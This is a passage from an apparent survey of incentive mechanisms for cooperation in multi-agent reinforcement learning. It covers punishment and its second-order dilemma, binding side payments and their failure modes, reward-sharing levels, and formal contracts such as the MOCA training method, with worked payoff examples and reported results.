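With only two agents, the one that benefits from cleaning cannot leave the payment to someone else, but in a larger group it can. In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2.4, an agent that contributes its unit gets back 0.8, so it loses 0.2, while each of the other two gains 0.8. A payment of 0.3 from one of them is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The agent that pays gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the third agent gains 0.8 without paying. Both therefore benefit from the contribution, but each gains more if the other pays for it.

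Rewarding others for cooperating is therefore itself a public good, and agents can free-ride on it, which researchers call a second-order dilemma. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes the same problem for punishment: punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, while everyone benefits from the deterrence. If nobody is willing to punish, cooperation can break down again. Punishment is also more wasteful than reward. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that a reward raises the total payoff when the recipient gains more than the giver gives up, whereas a punishment leaves both sides worse off.

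Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, worked out how this affects learners. In their game, ten agents could contribute to a public fund, take part without contributing, or opt out for a fixed reward. Simple policy-gradient learners went round in a cycle in which defectors exploited contributors until it became better to opt out. The researchers then added punishers, which contribute and also pay k = 0.35 for each defector to fine it 2. Raising the probability of punishing instead of the probability of merely contributing changes an agent's reward at the rate

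−k Σⱼ (probability that agent j defects)

where the sum runs over the other agents. If each of the nine others defects 10 per cent of the time, punishing costs an agent about 0.32 per round and brings it nothing that a mere contributor doesn't also get. The rate is negative as long as anyone might defect, so punishers give way to contributors, and defectors then return. In the researchers' calculations, cooperation collapsed from every starting point.

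Cooperation could last when punishers also fined contributors that failed to punish. That rule removes the advantage of leaving punishment to others, but a designer has to build it in.

### Homophily

Dong and colleagues proposed a different remedy based on homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In the ten-agent game, contributors and punishers behave alike except that only punishers fine defectors. They made the less common of these two types switch to the more common one with a probability of 0.2. This created a set of starting points from which the group reached stable cooperation. When punishers are the less common type, the same rule turns them into contributors, so it can preserve punishment but cannot start it.

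The agents trained for Cleanup and Harvest could reward or penalise each other, and a homophily term added to their learning objective pushed agents that behaved similarly in the game to give similar incentives. With five agents in Cleanup, one harvester first learned to reward the cleaners while the other harvesters benefited without doing so, and the group's reward rose and fell. As the homophily term took effect, all the harvesters began to reward the cleaners. The group settled with three harvesters and two cleaners after about 3.9 million steps.

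LIO learned to cooperate in Cleanup with three agents but was less effective with larger groups. When Dong and colleagues removed the homophily term from their own method, the method did worse than every baseline with five and ten agents, so the term seems to account for most of the improvement. However, a selfish agent would not choose to keep the term, because a harvester without it could stop giving rewards and still benefit from the clean river. Agents also lost only 0.1 when they gave a reward of 1.

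### Penalties that reward the punisher

Schmid and colleagues tried to make punishing profitable. Each agent simultaneously chooses a move and names an action to penalise. If its partner takes that action, a fine passes from the partner to the punisher, so the total reward stays the same.

If both agents in the running game always penalise defection with a fine f, the fine an agent collects from the other does not depend on its own move, and the gradient of its payoff in p is f − 1. Any fine above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice at every q. Schmid and colleagues used a fine of 2 in a somewhat milder prisoner's dilemma, where independent Q-learners reached full cooperation after about 500 steps. They then matched agents at random in public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 players. More than 90 per cent of the agents cooperated with fines, while cooperation without fines was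 low and unstable. However, these fines were large, from 20 to 300 when a contribution cost 1.

The weakness is that an agent can also fine its partner for cooperating. Once everyone cooperates, only fines on cooperation would bring in money, and they would do so every round. In the game with 64 players, about 50 cooperated and fined defection, about ten cooperated but fined cooperation, and about four defected and fined cooperation. Schmid and colleagues' analysis of the two-player game indicates that it has no stable equilibrium. They suggest that the learners settled on cooperation because they gradually stopped exploring, so agents that kept exploring might not have kept cooperating.

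Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call it unrealistic for punishers to profit directly from punishing. In their experiments, Schmid and colleagues' method earned less than independent learning in three of four games, because agents pursued the reward for punishing and neglected the game. In Tang and colleagues' method, the punisher loses as much reward as the target. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defection. The agent fines worse actions more heavily, and punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced defection.

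They tested the method in the Coin Game, a snowdrift game, a stag hunt and a foraging game. In the snowdrift game, an agent that clears snow loses 4 and all four agents gain 6. In the foraging game, some agents can pick forbidden berries, which ruins the supply for the rest. The table gives the group's total game reward over five runs.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
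| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| No reduction of useless punishment | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

The full method did best in all four games, and the detector was essential. Reducing useless punishment made almost no difference among agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting, but it saved money against scripted opponents that never changed their behaviour. The totals leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them.

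These results do not solve the second-order dilemma. Tang and colleagues' agents learn how to move, but they punish according to a fixed formula. In their proof for a public goods game with five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, an agent's gradient for contributing is −0.4 + 4δ, where δ is the fine from each of the other four. The reward an agent loses by punishing cancels out, since it loses the same amount whether or not it contributes. Contributing therefore becomes worthwhile once δ exceeds 0.1, if the others punish. An agent that could choose not to punish would avoid that loss and still benefit from the others' punishing.

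People often punish at their own expense. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) takes as its benchmark a human experiment in which the chance to punish raised contributions in the final round of a public goods game by about 12 tokens. Among language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The sanctions in the simulation worked differently from those in the human study, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

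### One payer for the whole group

A single authority that pays or taxes everyone has no other payer to free-ride on. *LOPT* (2023) trains a central planner to set taxes and allowances, and reports that the planner reached the optimum in the Escape Room and learned faster and more steadily than the baselines, including LIO. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) uses a language model as the planner in games that include Cleanup and an Escape Room with several levers. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a simple subsidy made a Q-learner choose a slower but cleaner action, which raised the combined reward of the learner and the subsidiser.

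Success in small groups has not always carried over to larger ones. *IQ-Flow* (2023) tested an earlier central method in the Escape Room. The method reached the best possible total of 28 with five agents, two of them needed at the lever. The method's developers had also reported reaching the optimum of 45 with ten agents, five of them needed at the lever, but *IQ-Flow* could not reproduce this and reported results similar to those of plain policy gradient.

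A central planner also needs the power to tax or the money to pay, and agents with different owners may not give it either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a similar objection to remedies that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm. It adds that researchers had not yet really applied learned incentives to language-model agents, or to real settings where agents can monitor and pay one another.

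## Binding payment offers: what they can achieve in theory

Agents may not need a central planner if they can commit, before anyone acts, to payments that depend on the outcome. A learner that can choose whether to give a gift usually learns to stop giving, but a binding offer removes that choice. Many economists expect such offers to work well because of a 1960 argument by Ronald Coase. He argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people who affect one another will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, one that no other outcome Pareto-dominates.

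### Paying for each other's cooperation

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, begin with a hopeful example, which is the running game with 1 added to every reward. Before playing, each agent promises to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. On the scale of the running game, the rewards become

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
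| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

When both agents cooperate, they pay each other 1 and the payments cancel. Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, but so are the other three outcomes, because a payment of exactly 1 leaves each agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. As in the first section, a learner has a reason to cooperate only if the payment exceeds 1.

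This calculation takes the promises as given. Selfish agents choose their promises too, and they may prefer different ones.

### An offer that upsets the agreement

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied a two-stage game. The players first simultaneously announce binding payments, with no upper limit. A payment can depend on what everyone does, including the payer. They then see all the announcements and choose their actions.

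Their main example is a public good for two players. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth another 3 to each.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. When both players contribute, either would gain 2 by withdrawing but would lower the other's payoff by 3, so each is better off paying the other 2 to contribute than letting them withdraw. If both promise this payment, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium of the altered game.

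But player 1 can do better with a different promise. Suppose player 2 still offers 2 for player 1's contribution, while player 1 offers player 2 slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for every contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs are then

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Player 1 does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 now does better by not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can predict this, and gets 0.1 by contributing alone but 0 by not contributing. In the only equilibrium, therefore, only player 2 contributes. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

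Player 1's promise to pay player 2 if player 1 itself contributes cancels more than half of what player 2 offered. Player 1 then has too little reason to contribute, so it has in effect committed itself to free-riding. Earlier economists had found in their models that offers to match contributions could restore efficiency. Jackson and Wilkie explain that those models let players pay only for what others did, which ruled out promises like player 1's.

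Each player can reason in the same way, and the general result depends on what each could get if it alone made offers, which Jackson and Wilkie call its "solo" payoff. In the example this is 3, because a player can pay the other just over 1 to contribute and keep nearly 3 of its own payoff of 4. A player can always cancel the other's offers by promising the same amounts back, and then add its own. So in any equilibrium where the players do not choose their offers at random, each must get at least 3. No such equilibrium exists, because the game never yields more than 4 in total. In every equilibrium, therefore, the players choose their offers at random, and the outcome is inefficient.

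### Why the running game escapes

The same deviation is not profitable in the running game. An agent that defects while paying its partner just over 1 to cooperate ends up with just under −1, which is no better than mutual cooperation. In general, the deviator gets almost T − (P − S), where P − S is what it has to pay a partner that expects it to defect. This exceeds R only if T − R, which Baumann calls greed, is larger than P − S, which he calls fear. In the public goods example greed is 2 and fear is 1, but in the running game both are 1.

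Each agent's solo payoff in the running game is −1, and the two agents can never get more than −2 in total. Mutual cooperation at −1 each is therefore the only outcome that can survive when agents make definite offers. It does so, for example, if each agent promises to pay its partner 1 whenever it defects and the partner cooperates. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the original game, does not survive, because either agent could improve on −2 by making an offer. Jackson and Wilkie give a similar pair of examples and conclude that the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order, so binding offers may solve one prisoner's dilemma and not another.

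The same reasoning shows whether offers help the players in other situations. If a steel mill's smoke harms a laundry and nothing the laundry does affects the mill, offers lead to an efficient outcome, as Coase expected. The laundry gets whatever is left after it has compensated the mill, so its best offer is also best for the two together. Two firms that compete on price can use offers to support the monopoly price. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, firms that choose how much to produce cannot sustain the monopoly outcome this way, to their customers' benefit, because each firm could secure at least 80 per cent of the monopoly profit if it were the only one making offers.

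A third player makes efficient outcomes much easier to support. Suppose player 1 wants to rule out one of its own actions and promises a large sum M to each of the others if it takes that action. In a two-player game, player 2 can cancel the promise by offering M back. With three players, player 2 would have to offer 2M to cancel both promises while receiving only M. Players can therefore make commitments that no single opponent will undo. The third player need not take part in the game and can just hold the deposits. This protection weakens if players can act as a group, because all the others together can cancel one player's promises.

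The order of the offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argued that order is largely unimportant as long as players can respond to each other's offers, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that offers made in turn allow more efficiency "of a certain type" than simultaneous ones. Another way to avoid the contest between offers is to have one agent propose a contract that the others can veto.

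### A promise to pay 20

Binding offers can also damage a game that already has a good equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues show this with a lopsided version of chicken, in which player 1 promises to pay player 2 an extra 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs before the promise | Payoffs after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| swerves | swerves | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| swerves | goes straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
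| goes straight | swerves | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| goes straight | goes straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff, 3, comes when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, which is an equilibrium of the original game. The promise makes swerving so costly for player 1 that going straight is better whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore swerves. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, while player 2 gets 0 instead of 2.

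The promise works because it is large. If the other player goes straight, player 1 originally gets 11 more by swerving, so a promise of less than 11 would leave the better equilibrium in place.

### Small commitments over many rounds

As a remedy, Geffner and colleagues propose limiting how much anyone can promise at once. In each round, every player may add at most a fixed amount to its promises for each possible outcome. It can promise to pay the money to another player or to destroy it. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to have another round. Unless all agree to continue, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

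They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they both choose A, and both get −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 2 always does better with A, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A. Yet they would get 7 in total if both chose B.

A single offer from player 1 might not help player 2. If player 1 promises to pay 1 when both choose B, player 2 gets −2 for choosing B, the same as for choosing A while player 1 chooses B. Both choosing B is then an equilibrium, and player 1 has no reason to offer more, although player 2 would have been better off at 0.

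With a limit of 1 per round, the players can reach a fairer division. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 another 1 if both choose B, which changes the payoffs for that outcome from (10, −3) to (4, 3) in total. The players then stop making offers and both choose B. If either departs from this plan at any point, they stop making offers at once and both choose A, which gives them 0 each.

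This threat works only if both players choosing A is still an equilibrium after a deviation. When both choose A, a player that switches to B alone loses 2. In one round, a player can change any of its own or its partner's payoffs by at most 1, which is too little to make switching worthwhile for either player. The other player then votes to stop, so the deviator never gets a second round to change the payoffs further. With unlimited promises, a player could eliminate the punishment equilibrium in a single move, much as player 1 did in chicken.

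The threat is less convincing late in the process. After four rounds, choosing B is already an equilibrium, with payoffs of 6 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1 stopped there, punishing player 1 by choosing A would also lower player 2's payoff by 1. The punishment is subgame-perfect because neither player gains by abandoning it alone, but two players who could talk again might agree to skip it, leaving player 1 with 6 instead of 4.

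### What the theorem guarantees

Geffner and colleagues prove a general version for any finite game and any number of players. Their result applies to any "non-degenerate" Nash equilibrium of the original game and any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does. For each such equilibrium and division, there is some limit on promises for which the extended game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly this division.

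An equilibrium is non-degenerate, roughly, if small changes to the payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place. Every action a player does not use must be strictly worse than those it uses, and the equations that make players indifferent between the actions they mix must have a unique solution. Most equilibria meet these conditions, but the theorem can fail for those that do not. In one of the paper's examples, two players get 5 each in equilibrium and could get 6 each elsewhere. Player 1 is indifferent about leaving the equilibrium, so a promise of even a tiny payment can destroy it. By making such a promise and stopping the process, player 1 can force an outcome that gives it at least 9 and leaves player 2 with 2.

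A second theorem covers players that can destroy their own reward but not pay each other. They can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than some equilibrium. In the running game with a limit of 0.5, for example, each agent could promise in three successive rounds to destroy another 0.5 of its reward if it defects on a cooperator. A lone defector would then get −1.5, less than the −1 it would get by cooperating. If both cooperated, neither would have to destroy anything.

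However, mutual defection would remain an equilibrium. The promises have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Learners that already defect would therefore keep defecting.

Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that proving an equilibrium exists does not guarantee that players will reach it. The schedule of promises might be too intricate for agents to discover. The gain can be divided in many ways, and each player prefers a different one. The promises could also create new bad equilibria. They reply that their proofs specify which promises to make, that players can agree on a default such as an equal split, and that nobody can be forced far from the original equilibrium because anyone can stop after the first round.

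These replies are better suited to agents that can follow a published plan than to learners that start from random behaviour. An independent learner would have to find a long sequence of small promises by trial and error, with no reward until the end. The number of rounds grows as the limit shrinks, and the theorem does not give a practical value for the limit. The players must also know each other's payoffs, and Geffner and colleagues leave open what happens when they do not.

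### Do people make and keep such bargains?

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested binding offers on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each player first named an amount to pay the other for cooperating. Both then saw the offers and chose whether to cooperate, and the computer enforced the payments. Players could not offer money for their own cooperation, so they could not make the move that upset the agreement in the public goods example.

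Qin had earlier worked out which payments can lead to cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under this rule. In the running game, his conditions allow only a payment of 1 from each agent, which leaves both indifferent. Charness and colleagues chose three games with a range of suitable payments to see which payments worked best. Each of the nine sessions had 16 students, who played 25 rounds with changing partners. In three of the sessions, the students could not make offers.

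| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian found a smaller increase, from 26 to 50 per cent. Their task was easier in one respect, because suitable payments could make cooperation dominant. In the three newer games, suitable payments produced something closer to a stag hunt. In Game 1, for instance, offers of 12 and 16 gave the players 44 and 48 if both cooperated, and 28 and 24 if both defected. In either case, neither player could gain by changing only its own choice.

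About two thirds of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but the players did not always cooperate afterwards. Offers that left at least one player indifferent were less effective than slightly more generous ones, by 18 to 38 percentage points depending on the game, which is a practical reason to pay more than the minimum that theory requires. The amount a player stood to receive affected its choice, but the amount it had promised to pay had no detectable effect.

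Among offers consistent with a cooperative equilibrium, equal ones led to mutual cooperation 77, 67 and 35 per cent of the time in the three games, compared with 40, 47 and 23 per cent for offers that widened the gap between the two players' rewards. The theory does not distinguish between these offers, so fairness, or the ease of recognising an equal exchange, seems to have helped people choose between equilibria. The researchers had deliberately recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science, and less practised players might have found the task harder.

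### How much reward do agents have to share?

Promising a payment for each outcome becomes laborious when a game has many states and actions. A simpler agreement is for all agents to share a fixed proportion of whatever they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied contracts in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If agent i earns rᵢ, it ends up with

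s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

As with the shared rewards in the section on gifts, an agent in the running game gains by cooperating only if each agent gives away more than a third of its reward, so the share s that it keeps must be below 2/3. When cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b, s must be below b/(b + c).

Willis and colleagues call this threshold the game's self-interest level, the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while making the outcome with the highest total reward dominant. In their own prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so the level is 3/4. A low level means that agents have to give away much of their reward before cooperating is in their interest. The level cannot fall below 1/n, because at that point every agent receives an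 equal share of the total and so does best by maximising it.

In larger groups, how much agents must give away can depend on who receives it. Willis and colleagues compared two three-player games in which cooperating again costs 1 and creates a benefit of 3. In one game the benefit is split between the other two players, and in the other it all goes to the next player in a circle. If agents share equally with everyone, the level is 3/5 in both games, so each agent must give away two fifths of its reward. In the circular game, an agent can instead give its whole share to the one player whose cooperation benefits it, and it then needs to give away only a quarter, as in the two-player game. Directing the shares does not help when the benefit is split.

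### Measuring the level with trained agents

The level of a simulated orchard cannot be calculated from a payoff table, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with the independent learners described in the first section, including the seven that stripped the orchard in Commons Harvest, and lowered s step by step as they continued training the same agents. Their estimate was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. This is a demanding test because agents that start out selfish have to leave a bad equilibrium as well as prefer a good one.

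| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest, total reward | Clean Up, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

In the orchard, the total nearly doubled when the share fell from 0.33 to 0.29, so the researchers put the level between those two values. In Clean Up, their version of the river-cleaning game, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29. With a share of 0.29, each agent gives away 71 per cent of its reward but still values an apple it picks itself two and a half times as much as one picked by any other agent. Sharing also allowed the agents to specialise. In one recorded Clean Up group, an agent cleaned full-time and got all its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

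The estimates depend partly on where learning starts. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only trained alone, the agents also learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. At such a share, some starting policies may still lead agents to the selfish outcome. Learning difficulties also affect the results. Even at the best share, seven agents harvested less from the orchard than one agent did alone. The researchers used only five training runs per environment and say that longer training could shift the estimates slightly.

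A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, shows why poor results from selfish learners do not prove that they face a social dilemma. Agents could eat red mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or green ones, which gave a larger total reward that everyone shared. Sharing rewards did not improve the outcome. The researchers found that eating green mushrooms was already in each agent's long-term interest, because it made more green ones grow, which other agents then ate. Agents that trained from the start in a full group failed to discover this. They needed practice in smaller groups rather than different incentives. In a smaller group, each agent received more from a green mushroom.

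In all these experiments, the researchers chose the shares and imposed them on every agent. Willis and colleagues describe two ways of letting agents find the shares themselves. In Gemp and colleagues' method, agents learn during training how much of each other's losses to bear, with the aim of raising total reward at the worst equilibrium they might reach. Schmid and colleagues proposed a market in which agents buy and sell stakes in each other's future rewards. Each agent has to judge what a stake is worth before it knows how the sale will change the other agent's behaviour.

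## Contracts among reinforcement learners

Contracts let agents decide for themselves how much reward to share, whereas Willis and colleagues made that decision for them. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell borrowed the idea from economics, where a formal contract states in advance who will owe what to whom. They presented the method at a conference in 2023, and *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) is a journal version that develops it further.

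Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract and every other agent accepts or refuses it. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game without the contract. If all accept, the contract's payments are binding, but each agent still chooses its own actions. Each agent learns from its own reward, including the payments.

Write rᵢ(s, a) for agent i's reward in the original game when the agents take the joint action a in state s, and θᵢ(s, a) for what the contract pays agent i in that case, which is negative if agent i is the one paying. The new reward is

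rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where Σᵢ θᵢ(s, a) = 0

Contract payments sum to zero, so unlike acknowledgement tokens, they do not add to the agents' total reward. Agents with different owners could therefore settle the payments in ordinary money.

### A fine of 1.5

Suppose agent 1 proposes that whoever defects in the running game pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
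|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

These are the payoffs from the first section, where each agent promised 1.5 for the other's cooperation. Agent 1's expected reward is again −2 + 0.5p + 0.5q, so cooperation is dominant, but now neither agent can refuse to pay. Any other fine above 1 also makes cooperation dominant, as with Schmid and colleagues' fines.

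Both agents also have a reason to agree. Once they have learned how to play with and without the contract, each gets −1 with it and −2 without it. If agent 2 accepts with probability v, its expected reward is −2 + v, so learning from its own reward leads it to accept. Agent 1 gains just as much by proposing the contract.

The vote also stops an agent from changing the game against the others' wishes. In the lopsided game of chicken, player 1's promise to pay 20 cut player 2's payoff from 2 to 0. If the promise had needed player 2's consent, player 2 could have refused and kept its payoff of 2.

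### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Geffner and colleagues proved that small promises can support at least one good equilibrium. Haupt and colleagues proved a stronger result for contracts, that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare if the agents can observe the game fully and the set of permitted contracts is rich enough.

The proof looks at what the proposer, agent 1, could write. Let W* be the highest total reward the n agents can reach together, and let dᵢ be what agent i gets if someone refuses and they play the original game. Agent 1 can propose a contract with two parts. One part specifies the actions that produce W* and fines any agent that departs from them by more than it could gain. The other part adds fixed payments that leave each of the other agents with dᵢ + ε, where ε is a small positive amount. They all do better by accepting, and agent 1 keeps

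W* − Σ dᵢ − (n − 1)ε

where the sum runs over the other agents. Now suppose that some equilibrium produced a total W below W*. Each of the others can make sure of dᵢ by refusing, so agent 1 would have at most W − Σ dᵢ. With a small enough ε, the two-part contract would give it more. Agent 1 would therefore change its proposal, which means that the supposed equilibrium was not one.

Full observation matters because agents can't fine an offence they don't observe. The set of contracts must also include the fines and fixed payments used in the proof. If the agents in the running example could agree only on fines of up to 0.5, defection would stay dominant under every contract.

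If several agents vote simultaneously, two of them may both refuse a good contract, and neither can do better by changing its vote alone. Voting in turn avoids this. The argument also holds only if the agents play the same way after any refusal as they would without a proposal. Suppose the players in the chicken example settle on payoffs of 2 and 0 if player 1 proposes nothing, but switch to the other equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 and 2, whenever player 2 refuses a contract. Player 2 then refuses anything that gives it less than 2. The most they can get together is 3, so player 1 can keep at most 1 by proposing a contract. It does better by proposing nothing and taking 2, which leaves the total at 2. The running game has only one equilibrium, so this problem cannot arise there.

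Real sets of contracts are seldom as rich as the theorem requires. Haupt and colleagues also show that richer sets lead to higher welfare in general, even when agents observe only part of their environment. Intuitively, a proposer who can hold the others to what they would get without a contract keeps any increase in total welfare, so it picks the contract that makes the total highest. Adding contracts to the set cannot lower that maximum. But learners have to find good contracts by trial and error, which takes longer when there are more to try.

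### The proposer's advantage

The theorem concerns total welfare. The proposer decides how to divide it and takes nearly all the gain. In the running game, agent 1 could add to the contract a fixed fee of 0.9 that agent 2 pays whatever either agent does. The fee does not change either agent's incentive to cooperate, so both still do. Agent 1 ends up with −0.1 and agent 2 with −1.9, which agent 2 accepts because it would get −2 by refusing. Social welfare is −2, the same as under the even-handed contract.

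A designer can prevent this by allowing only contracts that treat the agents alike, though this leaves fewer contracts to choose from. Choosing the proposer at random would give each agent −1 on average, but the payoffs in any single game would still be unequal.

The theorem can fail if both agents propose contracts, even though this seems fairer. Suppose they propose at the same time, and a contract takes effect only if both name the same one. Each asks for the fine of 1.5 plus a fee of 1.1 for itself. Because the proposals differ, no contract takes effect, and both agents defect and get −2. An agent that switched to the other's contract would get −2.1, so neither switches, and mutual defection is an equilibrium again. Letting agent 2 make a counter-offer after refusing would only move the advantage to agent 2. It would turn down any first offer that left it much below 0, because as the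 last proposer it could take nearly the whole gain.

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies how learning affects fairness when one party always writes the contract. It uses a gentler version of the Coin Game, in which an agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, and incurs a cost for its actions. A third learner, the "principal", offers both agents the same share of the reward from the coins they collect and keeps the rest. The agents differ in skill, which scales their rewards, and the principal does not know their skill levels. The principal learns much more slowly than the agents, which gives them time to respond to its offers.

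The table compares four arrangements. Equality is 1 when all parties, including the principal if there is one, have the same wealth.

| Arrangement | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 18.0 | 0.95 |
| Greedy principal | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Fixed contract | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.95 |
| Principal penalised for unequal wealth | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.99 |

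The greedy principal destroyed almost all the wealth, whereas a greedy proposer in the theorem maximises it. The form of contract may explain the difference. The proposer in the theorem can charge a fixed fee, which takes reward from an agent without changing its incentives. A principal that can set only a share gives the agents less reason to collect coins whenever it takes more for itself.

Penalising the principal for differences in wealth among all three parties restored the total. If the penalty covered only differences between the two agents, the principal could avoid it by leaving both with nothing. The agents would still have been better off without a principal, because the two of them alone shared 44.6, while all three parties shared 45.5 almost equally under the penalty.

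### Five games and their contracts

Haupt and colleagues tested contracts in two single-move games and three simulated environments, with groups of two, four and eight agents and five training runs for each setting. They compared the results with those of agents that trained separately without contracts, agents that could give gifts, and a joint controller trained to maximise total reward. They designed each game's form of contract by hand.

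| Game | Payment under the contract |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | a defector pays the others |
| Public goods | an agent pays the others for what it does not contribute |
| Harvest | an agent pays the others for picking an apple with few others near it |
| Cleanup | the others pay an agent for the waste it removes |
| Traffic | an ambulance pays the cars ahead for letting it through first |

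The agents only had to agree on the size of the payment. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) describes this as a limitation, because the agents negotiate one parameter of a contract that someone else wrote. In Harvest and Cleanup, the form of the contract already contains much of the solution. A researcher who writes a contract about sparse apples, for example, has already worked out why the orchard collapses.

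When agents learned to propose, vote and act all at once, ordinary deep reinforcement learning was enough in the simple games but not in the larger ones.

The running game shows one way this learning can fail. Payments sum to zero, so a contract cannot raise the agents' average reward until it changes what they do. Suppose that, early in training, agent 1 cooperates 60 per cent of the time and agent 2 cooperates 40 per cent of the time, with or without a contract. Under the 1.5 contract, agent 2 pays an average of 0.9 in fines and receives 0.6. It loses 0.3 by accepting, so it learns to refuse. Once it refuses, the agents get no more practice under the contract and never learn that it would have led them both to a reward of −1.

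### Learning to play first and to bargain second

Haupt and colleagues dealt with this problem by splitting the training in two, a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a single policy learns to serve many goals and receives the current goal as part of its input.

In the first phase, the training program draws contracts at random and imposes them, and the agents learn to act well under them. Each agent's policy takes the contract's terms as an input, so one network learns to act under every contract. In the second phase, the program freezes these policies, and the agents learn only what to propose and what to accept.

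If the program draws fines between 0 and 2 in the running game, the agents learn in the first phase to defect when the fine is below 1 and cooperate when it is above 1. When bargaining begins, about half of all random proposals immediately give each agent −1, and the other half give each agent −2. Agent 1 can observe the value of a good proposal the first time it makes one, and agent 2 can observe the value of accepting it.

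Two-phase training made up most of the shortfall left by ordinary training in the larger games, except in Harvest. Contracts can only correct incentives, and Harvest may be hard for other reasons, as Willis and colleagues' results with shared rewards also suggest.

MOCA lets agents refuse a contract only in the second phase. In the first, they must all practise together under contracts that none of them has agreed to, a drawback that the rewards do not reflect. One developer can arrange this for its own agents, but separate owners would first have to cooperate on the training.

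Learners also need more practice as the group and the range of contracts grow. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a fine on each unit kept makes contributing worthwhile if it exceeds 1 − 1.5/n, where n is the number of players. This threshold is 0.25 for two players and about 0.81 for eight. If the program draws fines evenly between 0 and 1, three quarters of them work in the smaller group but fewer than one fifth in the larger. Christoffersen's MIT graduate thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, lists larger groups as future work.

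*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes the same obstacle for a designer searching automatically for good contracts. Testing each candidate requires training a group of agents under it, and the number of possible situations and joint actions grows exponentially with the group's size.

### Binding actions instead of payments

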